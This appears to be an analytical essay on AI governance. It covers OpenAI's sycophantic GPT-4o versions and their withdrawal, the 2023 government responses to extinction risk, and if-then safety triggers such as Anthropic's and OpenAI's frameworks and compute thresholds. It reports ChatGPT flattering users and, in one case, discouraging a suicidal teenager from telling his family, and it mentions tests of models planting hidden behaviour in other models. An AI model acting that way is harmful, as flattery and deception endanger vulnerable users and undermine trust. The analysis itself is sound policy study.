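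OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. One had jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A blogger's *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* called that explanation "paper thin". The fuller review, published days later, mostly answered this criticism.

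The quick rollback fixed less than it seemed to. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. The company wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding, and GG or closely related versions stayed in service until August. In a July podcast, Chen praised OpenAI for treating the episode with "the appropriate level of gravity". That praise is fair for OpenAI's handling of HH, which lasted a few days, but hard to accept for its handling of GG.

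Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH cannot account for most of these cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had crises anyway, so the number of cases doesn't show how many it caused. Some of the conversations are much stronger evidence, because they show ChatGPT making things worse.

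After the review, OpenAI promised to treat a model's bad behavior, including a bad personality, as a reason to block its release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to test models for sycophancy.

### The removal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been their default for 451 days. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

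In an interview with Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley explained that most people found a menu of models confusing and OpenAI wanted to choose for them. He said cost was not the motive. The company had kept the old models for subscribers on its $200 plan because it expected them to care, and it already gave developers and large businesses notice before retiring a model. It hadn't realized how many devoted users were on the cheaper plans. At a dinner described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman said the company had "screwed some things up". It had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model.

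OpenAI had grounds to doubt that assumption. Altman had said publicly that the company had been tracking users' attachment for about a year. And when Replika scaled back its chatbots' romantic features in 2023, many users were distraught and described a profound sense of loss. But the relevant knowledge was scattered within OpenAI. Safety staff treated attachment as a hazard to reduce, while the product team was trying to simplify a menu, and nobody seems to have connected the two and asked what attached users would do when OpenAI removed the model.

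Protest posts give a rough idea of what people missed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days in August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 percent described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both. Lai also linked the loss of choice to complaints about users' rights, though posts from a single moment can't show that one caused the other. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reads the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. That fits many of the posts, but not the person who had built a creative business around GPT-4o and lost access to the model without notice.

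The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, far too few to show how most users felt. Altman said that a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model, and OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people.

ChatGPT's usage continued to grow during the protest, but Turley said that the data might not show what the most committed users felt. In August OpenAI gave complaints more weight than good metrics, after putting good metrics ahead of its testers' unease in April. It may have learned from April, but the August complaints came from paying customers in public, which any company would find harder to ignore than a few uneasy employees.

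OpenAI was less clearly right to bring GPT-4o back. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI gave the old model back to the people most attached to it, some of whom were probably among the most vulnerable. But taking it away overnight could also have hurt them. Announcing a withdrawal date a few months ahead would have avoided most of both harms, and OpenAI already gave notice to its business customers.

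In September Turley confirmed a compromise under which ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which one the user had chosen. In October he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI offered friendlier personalities and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Daily use had also counted in HH's favor, so the company was again pursuing a measure that had misled it in April.

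On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks, saying that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates its share among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some GPT-4o users were already building their own replacements.

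## 2023: governments turn to extinction risk, and whether they overreacted

Officials in London, Washington and Brussels learned from ChatGPT how far language models had come. By the end of 2023 they were publicly discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity. They had also made many promises and drafted some rules, but very little of this required developers to do anything.

### From GPT-4 to Bletchley Park

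OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. On May 30 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

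British ministers changed course most visibly. In March they had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, who would follow principles without legal force. On April 24 they announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Their press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mostly about growth. The money was for infrastructure, public services and a "sovereign" British capability. Ministers promised safe and reliable models but did not mention extinction.

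Eight weeks later they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and made safety research a key focus (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, describes the later changes. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The taskforce's original work was on adoption and national capability, so the £100 million that people associate with extinction risk began as industrial policy. That work stayed with the science and technology department.

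On July 21 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a set of safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow … A.I. safety rules* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists their promises, including security tests before release, sharing information about risks and spending on cybersecurity. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to address subjects from biological weapons to discrimination and required the developers of the largest models to report to the government.

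Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Beforehand he pressed other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). In a speech on October 26 he raised the prospect of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence (Heale 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). His guests included the American vice president, the president of the European Commission, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk called China's attendance "essential". Gill judged that Sunak could point to some real successes from the summit (*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*). Sunak went further, saying its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance in favor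 of humanity*).

In December, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 draft had lacked.

| Measure | What it promised or set out | Legal duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, April | Safety research, with early or priority access to companies' models | None |
| White House commitments, July | Tests, shared information, cybersecurity | None |
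| US executive order, October | Standards, guidance and studies by federal agencies | Reports on the training and safety tests of the largest models, from early 2024 |
| Bletchley summit, November | International cooperation on the most capable models | None |
| EU AI Act, December | Documentation for general-purpose models, and risk assessments for the most powerful | None until August 2025 |

Sunak's warnings were much stronger than his policy. In the same October speech, he said that nobody needed to lose sleep over losing control of AI and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The charge of overreaction therefore needs to be assessed separately for the speeches and the measures.

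### Unreliable probabilities

Some critics thought governments had no sound basis for taking extinction risk seriously. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has few ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. No past event resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't count past cases as a car insurer counts accidents. They also lack a theory of how AI and its governance will develop, whereas astronomers can work out the odds of a giant asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

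In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero.

A good record on other questions doesn't help to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Someone who habitually exaggerates remote dangers can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that exaggeration is common, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and many forecasters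 belong to circles that already worry about extinction.

Their conclusion is partly political. They think a government should be able to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, and that it can't do so with figures like these. Their example is a ban on releasing models for anyone to download and modify. This is a strong argument against such a ban, but no government in the table imposed one. It is a much weaker argument against paying for research, because unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low, and not knowing whether the chance is 3 percent or a tenth of that is a reason to study it.

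The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, wrote the most direct reply. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main target was a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In his view, people who want to set the danger aside need to be much more certain than people who want it investigated, because their being wrong would do more harm. NASA's managers told the Challenger inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

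Price suggests commercial aviation, with perhaps one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling for the risk that people should accept from AI. The comparison is loose, because airlines repeat the same flight many times and can count their failures. More importantly, Price's rule covers only two of the yardstick's four terms, the probability and the size of the loss. The rule supports taking the danger seriously, but it can't show that a particular summit or taskforce would reduce the danger or be worth the money.

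### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

*Nature* also complained that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, a complaint that is still common. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks matter but argues that the movements most worried about them receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

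Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what the news was about. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

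The table shows the change the extinction headlines produced relative to the control group. The earlier figures for capability come from the February experiment, and those for likelihood and impact come from May.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
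| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general. Participants in the June experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

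This is good evidence about readers in the short run, although by 2024 the participants had lived through a year of extinction headlines, and five more may not have added much. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can rate both dangers highly, but a minister who spends time on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happened to official agendas, funding and expertise.

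The strongest evidence for that kind of distraction comes from Britain. In July 2023 the government disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI across the economy. In September it disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose work covered the benefits of data and AI for society. The minister responsible told the Lords committee that the government had done this to be more agile, not because it had lost interest. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. But the government's chief scientific adviser said that the work had stayed balanced even as the rhetoric changed, and in June ministers had announced £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI.

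There is less sign of distraction in Washington or Brussels. Biden's order dealt with discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic misuse. European legislators kept their strict rules on uses such as hiring and added rules for general-purpose models. Congress is harder to judge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, feared that it would focus on AI briefly and then move on, having addressed only the issues that dominated the debate at the time.

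### Who was paying for the advice

Venkatasubramanian was speaking to Politico, whose reporter Brendan Bordelon investigated the people advising Congress in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had long worried about extinction. It funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

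The foundation had also given $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation for research on advanced AI, nearly $100 million to a technology center at Georgetown University, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement. It had financial and personal ties to the developers too. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

The critics Bordelon cited feared that Congress would neglect present harms and adopt a licensing system for advanced AI that only the largest companies could comply with. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the big companies and spare their smaller rivals. A RAND researcher had sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the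 document wasn't final. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs, although a 2022 document had said the program would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks.

The network did have influence, and secrecy made it look worse. But both Horizon's director and his critics told Bordelon that the network was providing expertise Congress lacked, because so few congressional staff understood the technology. Who funds an argument is also a poor guide to whether it is right. The critics had interests as well. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many investments in AI, warned the Lords committee against letting "speculative claims of AI risk" create a government-protected cartel.

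Industry influence may well have shaped the American response, but if so, the result looks more like too little regulation than too much. Congress did not enact licensing in 2023, and a co-founder of Anthropic had publicly opposed it. The companies that were the supposed beneficiaries instead made a list of promises that they were free to interpret and break.

Hogarth's appointment raised a similar worry in Britain, because he had invested in companies that the taskforce would deal with. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments and the change in policy, but it criticized the government for not setting a deadline to publicly confirm that the safeguards were complete.

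### Too narrow, and also too weak

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses before it published its findings in February 2024. It said ministers faced a "Goldilocks problem". They could regulate too strictly, as Parliament did when it required a person with a red flag to walk in front of motorcars, or too late, as when it waited until 1983 to make drivers wear seatbelts, which had existed since 1885. The committee thought the government was now moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It argued that Britain would neglect the commercial side of AI and then lose the people who knew enough to make the technology safe.

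That complaint is truer of ministers' speeches than of their spending plans. In 2023 they also promised £900 million for a supercomputer and other research computing, and then another £500 million. Together, these sums were fourteen times what they had promised the taskforce.

The committee called concern about extinction "exaggerated", and judged extinction almost certain not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, which would leave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. In the same paragraph the committee called the danger a "remote chance", which on that scale means 5 percent or less. Its members probably didn't mean the words so exactly, but they should have given their odds in figures, since they were accusing others of exaggerating.

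The same committee thought that ministers had done too little about smaller catastrophes. It thought it unlikely that an event would cause more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage within three years, but could not rule it out. The chief scientific adviser confirmed that nobody had agreed on warning signs for such an event, although agreed signs existed for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought that relying on a few firms' voluntary promises "would be naïve".

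Defenders of the 2023 measures can answer that they imposed little burden, were mostly voluntary and were easy to undo. Later events confirm the last point. A new president revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Paris summit that February replaced the caution of Bletchley with what RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls "boosterism". But defenders who argue this concede much of what the committee said about the measures' weakness. A measure that a company can ignore puts little burden on the company, but it also gives the public little protection if the company ignores it.

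One good reason to begin with voluntary tests was that in 2023 nobody knew how to write a safety test that a law could require every model to pass. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from advanced models was "still nascent", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers could not estimate the odds of a catastrophic failure, which the nuclear industry is required to do. A law could still have required companies to give the government access to their models, which would have been a small burden on them.

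### What £100 million had to achieve

Britain's taskforce is the easiest of these measures to judge by the yardstick, because it had a published price. Suppose that its work would prevent 1 percent of a £1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is then

£100 million ÷ (£1 trillion × 1%) = 1%

The £100 million is a single sum, not a yearly cost, so this is the chance of the loss happening at any time while the work is still useful. Both assumptions are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each.

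| Size of the loss | Work prevents 0.1% | Work prevents 1% | Work prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | Never worth it | 100% | 10% |
| £100 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| £1 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| £10 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

In the government's risk register, an event counts as catastrophic once losses reach around £10 billion. If AI could do no worse than that, the taskforce was hard to justify on money alone, though deaths would add to the loss. For larger disasters, a much lower probability would be enough to justify it. The institute that replaced it expected to spend about £400 million by the end of the decade, including the first £100 million, which makes every probability in the table four times as high.

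Extinction would be a far larger loss. If it is valued at £100 trillion, roughly £1.5 million for each person in Britain, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate implies an expected loss of £380 billion, and the taskforce would pay for itself by removing 1 part in 3,800 of that. But the forecast runs to 2100, and research from 2023 will lose its value long before then. If only a hundredth of the risk falls in the years when the research still matters, the taskforce would have to remove about 2.6 percent of the risk in those years, which is a lot to expect of a small public body. The result also depends on the value assigned to extinction, and a different value could reverse it.

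The most important assumption is the share prevented, which depends on the taskforce's powers. The taskforce could study a model if the developer kept its promise of access, but it could not order the developer to change or withhold the model. If that weakness cut the share prevented from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the break-even probability for a £1 trillion loss would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. So the critics who found the measures too weak also gave a reason to doubt that the money was well spent.

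The better argument for the taskforce is that it was buying information. In a hypothetical case, compulsory tests would cost £2 billion and prevent a tenth of a £1 trillion loss, and the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. Introducing the tests without knowing which is true yields an average net gain of £550 million. If officials could find out first, they would introduce the tests only in the dangerous case, and the average gain would be £1.5 billion. Finding out is therefore worth £950 million, so a £100 million taskforce would need only about a one-in-nine chance of doing so to justify its cost.

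On these figures the taskforce was worth the money and not an overreaction, though it was less good value than its defenders suggest. It also displaced other work, since ministers had first promised the money for public services and British industry. Ministers did not say in 2023 which findings would lead them to legislate, so they were paying for research without having decided how to act on the results.

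### What later events can show

The absence of human extinction or a £1 trillion disaster caused by AI since 2023 is very weak evidence that the fears were overblown, though some people take it as proof. Someone who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, spread evenly over the years, would have expected a 99.9 percent chance of reaching the end of 2026 safely, which is almost the same as the 100 percent a skeptic would have expected.

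The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 counts against anyone who predicted one within two or three years, in proportion to the odds they gave. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk gave neither a date nor a probability, so events can neither refute nor confirm it.

Progress in AI is more informative. The Lords committee thought that leaps in capability were possible within three years. The International Mathematical Olympiad result of July 2025 came within eighteen months, and the superforecasters had considered it very unlikely. The committee was right to expect surprises, and ministers were right to want people in government who could examine them. But a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, so the committee's prediction about catastrophes, which runs until February 2027, has to be judged separately.

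The reversal of 2025 is also weak evidence, because a new American president with different views would probably have revoked the order whether or not it was working. But the revocation removed provisions on discrimination as well as those on catastrophic misuse, which is evidence that concern about extinction had not crowded out everything else.

The British institute's record could eventually be the best evidence about the decision of 2023. If its tests have led developers to fix dangerous faults before release, it has prevented some share of the harm, which nobody could have known it would do when ministers set the budget. That would not prove that £100 million was the right sum, just as a claim on an insurance policy doesn't prove that the premium was fair, nor would a disaster prove that the sum was too small. An inquiry after an AI disaster would find plenty of warnings from 2023, but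 it would be judging them in hindsight, like Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors.

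## 2023 and 2024: developers and governments set triggers in advance

From September 2023, several developers and governments wrote down which findings about AI risk would make them act, something British ministers had not done. A pre-committed trigger is a condition set in advance that requires a stated action once it is met. The alternative is discretionary judgment, or deciding what to do only when the event happens.

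### Why tie your own hands

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed what was wrong with a standard argument for discretion over rules. The argument was that people who are free to choose can always do what a rule would have required, and can do something else if the rule turns out to be a bad one. According to Fischer (1988), this argument weakened the general case for monetary rules until 1977.

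One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses exist, a dam will be worth building, so they build the houses and the government builds the dam. Suppose living on the plain is worth an extra $10 million to the residents, and a $30 million dam would save $50 million of houses. Once the houses are there, any sensible official will build the dam. But the country has then paid $30 million for a benefit of $10 million, and a ban on building would have left it $20 million better off.

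Nobody involved is foolish or dishonest. Making a promise can be the best choice even if keeping it later is not, because the promise helps early on by changing what other people do. When the time comes to keep it, that benefit has passed and only the drawbacks remain.

An AI developer's promise to pause if a model proves dangerous may help its security team get its budget, encourage rivals to promise the same, and persuade legislators that a law can wait. By the time a model meets the condition, the developer has already had these benefits and paid for the training, and pausing would mostly lose it customers.

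Rules also protect against bad decision-makers. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that officials are sometimes misguided, greedy or short-sighted, and suggests that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or special interests rather than the problem Kydland and Prescott described. For a company under commercial pressure, this argument probably matters more than Kydland and Prescott's. A rule against releasing a model that made its testers uneasy would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic model HH in April 2025.

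### What a rule cannot foresee

Triggers set in advance can miss risks that developers and governments didn't expect. The developers who wrote triggers in 2023 were thinking mainly of weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, so their triggers were poorly suited to what happened to distressed ChatGPT users in 2025. OpenAI did track "persuasion", but its sample tests mostly concerned politics, donations and phishing.

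Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are simple, so that everyone can see when an official breaks one, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". But somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, so even their scheme leaves some discretion. In practice, people have to choose how much discretion to leave and who gets it. A trigger is best for a danger that people can describe beforehand and that gives them little time to react. For other dangers, someone needs the authority to act without a trigger.

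### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to help develop the idea of triggers for AI. He explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards are not in place, the developer delays release or further development.

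His main example concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is that a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He has in mind a person with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire must make sure that determined users cannot get such advice from it and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release or even store the model.

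Nobody can test this directly, because that would require volunteers to build a weapon. Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 gave the model tasks much easier than the real one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails such a test probably could not do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

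Setting triggers in advance is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year should want the commitment, and someone who thinks it will never arrive should expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. But a skeptic who expects false alarms still has a reason to object.

Karnofsky saw limits to these commitments. He thought voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, tests could probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and harms that build up over many small incidents might be better handled by noticing and reacting. He hoped regulators could turn proven commitments into law, perhaps in as little as two years. He has since joined Anthropic, where he works on designing its own policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden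 Karnofsky*.

### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold for that indicator, a required action, someone who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and a penalty for failing to act. Developers and governments specified these parts very unevenly in the triggers they set in 2023 and 2024.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act | US executive order |
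|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Tests in four risk categories | Each company chooses | Training compute | Training compute |
| Threshold | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | High or Critical risk | Risk that the company calls intolerable | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Required action | Pause until safeguards are ready | No release above Medium, no further development above High | No development or release if safeguards fall short | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | Report training and safety tests |
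| Decision-maker | The company | Chief executive; the board can reverse | The company | European Commission | Commerce Department |
| Penalty | None stated | None stated | None stated | Fines | None in the order itself |

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks from its models. The policy defined a catastrophe as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set up "AI safety levels", loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would need level 3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic did not define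 level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

Anthropic deliberately excluded other companies' language models from the comparison with textbooks, which ruled out one form of the sliding standard. It wrote that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

Anthropic also tried to catch a model before it became dangerous. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, and to set the warning at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just avoided the warning at one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. That would leave some time to finish testing while training continued, but only if Anthropic could predict the dangerous level, and it later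 admitted that it could not do so confidently with its methods.

Anthropic's test for self-replication was unusually specific. It listed five sample tasks, such as planting a hidden behavior in another language model, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Passing half of the tasks triggered the warning. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of tries has a 65 percent chance of passing such a task, so Anthropic chose to risk false alarms.

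OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical for cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. For example, a model would rate High on cyberattacks if it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. Anthropic's threshold instead measured what a model could do without safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove them.

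OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, but the chief executive made the decision and could act without the group. The board could reverse his decision. OpenAI also promised yearly safety drills and a continuing search for dangers outside the four categories, which sensibly left room for judgment.

Governments encouraged this approach. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds and safeguards beforehand and be prepared to pause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set its own threshold for "intolerable" risk and, "in the extreme", would not develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below that threshold (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*,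 AGORA, 2024). The commitments extended the approach to companies that had not published such frameworks, but left them to decide nearly every part of the trigger. Twenty-seven countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

### Counting operations

Legislators wanted something easier to measure than danger, and chose training compute. A common estimate for a language model is

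operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is roughly 30 times higher, and the US threshold of 10^26 is roughly 300 times higher. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the EU threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties and can be fined for breaching them, while the US order required only reports.

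A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Stokey describes a similar choice for a central bank. The bank can fix its exchange rate, where everyone will see a broken promise, or control the growth of the money supply, which may be more closely tied to inflation but is harder for outsiders to check. It should use whichever tracks inflation better if it can bind itself, but if it relies on its reputation, it may do better with the one that people can see. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to the real concern than compute is, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account of the results. It is therefore reasonable to use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide which are dangerous.

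Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weakened compute as an indicator even for that purpose, because their abilities can rise sharply with little extra training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, and then uses another 4 percent to teach it to reason. The total is only 5.2 × 10^24. If the model then does a hundred times as much work on each answer, it may solve problems that it could not solve before, but that work does not count as training.

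The threshold still covers the largest models, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Anthropic's policy dealt with part of the problem by also requiring tests every three months, to detect improvements made after the main training. A law could likewise use compute to select models and then require repeated tests of what they can do.

### When most alarms are false

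Capability tests make mistakes too. Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. The share of alarms that are true is

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

When a test that sounds 90 percent accurate raises an alarm, it is therefore wrong about two times in three. Running several tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer runs four tests, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate and independent errors, a safe model has a 34 percent chance of setting off at least one.

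Alarms are still worth heeding, because a model that sets one off has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 5 percent before the test. But the response to an alarm also matters. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, that a long pause would prevent all of it at a cost of $4 billion, and that a short pause for a second test would cost $200 million. Suppose also that the second test is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent of the first test's.

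| Response to an alarm | Average cost per alarm, including harm |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | $3.2 billion |
| Always make a long pause | $4 billion |
| Short pause and second test, then a long pause only if it agrees | $1.95 billion |

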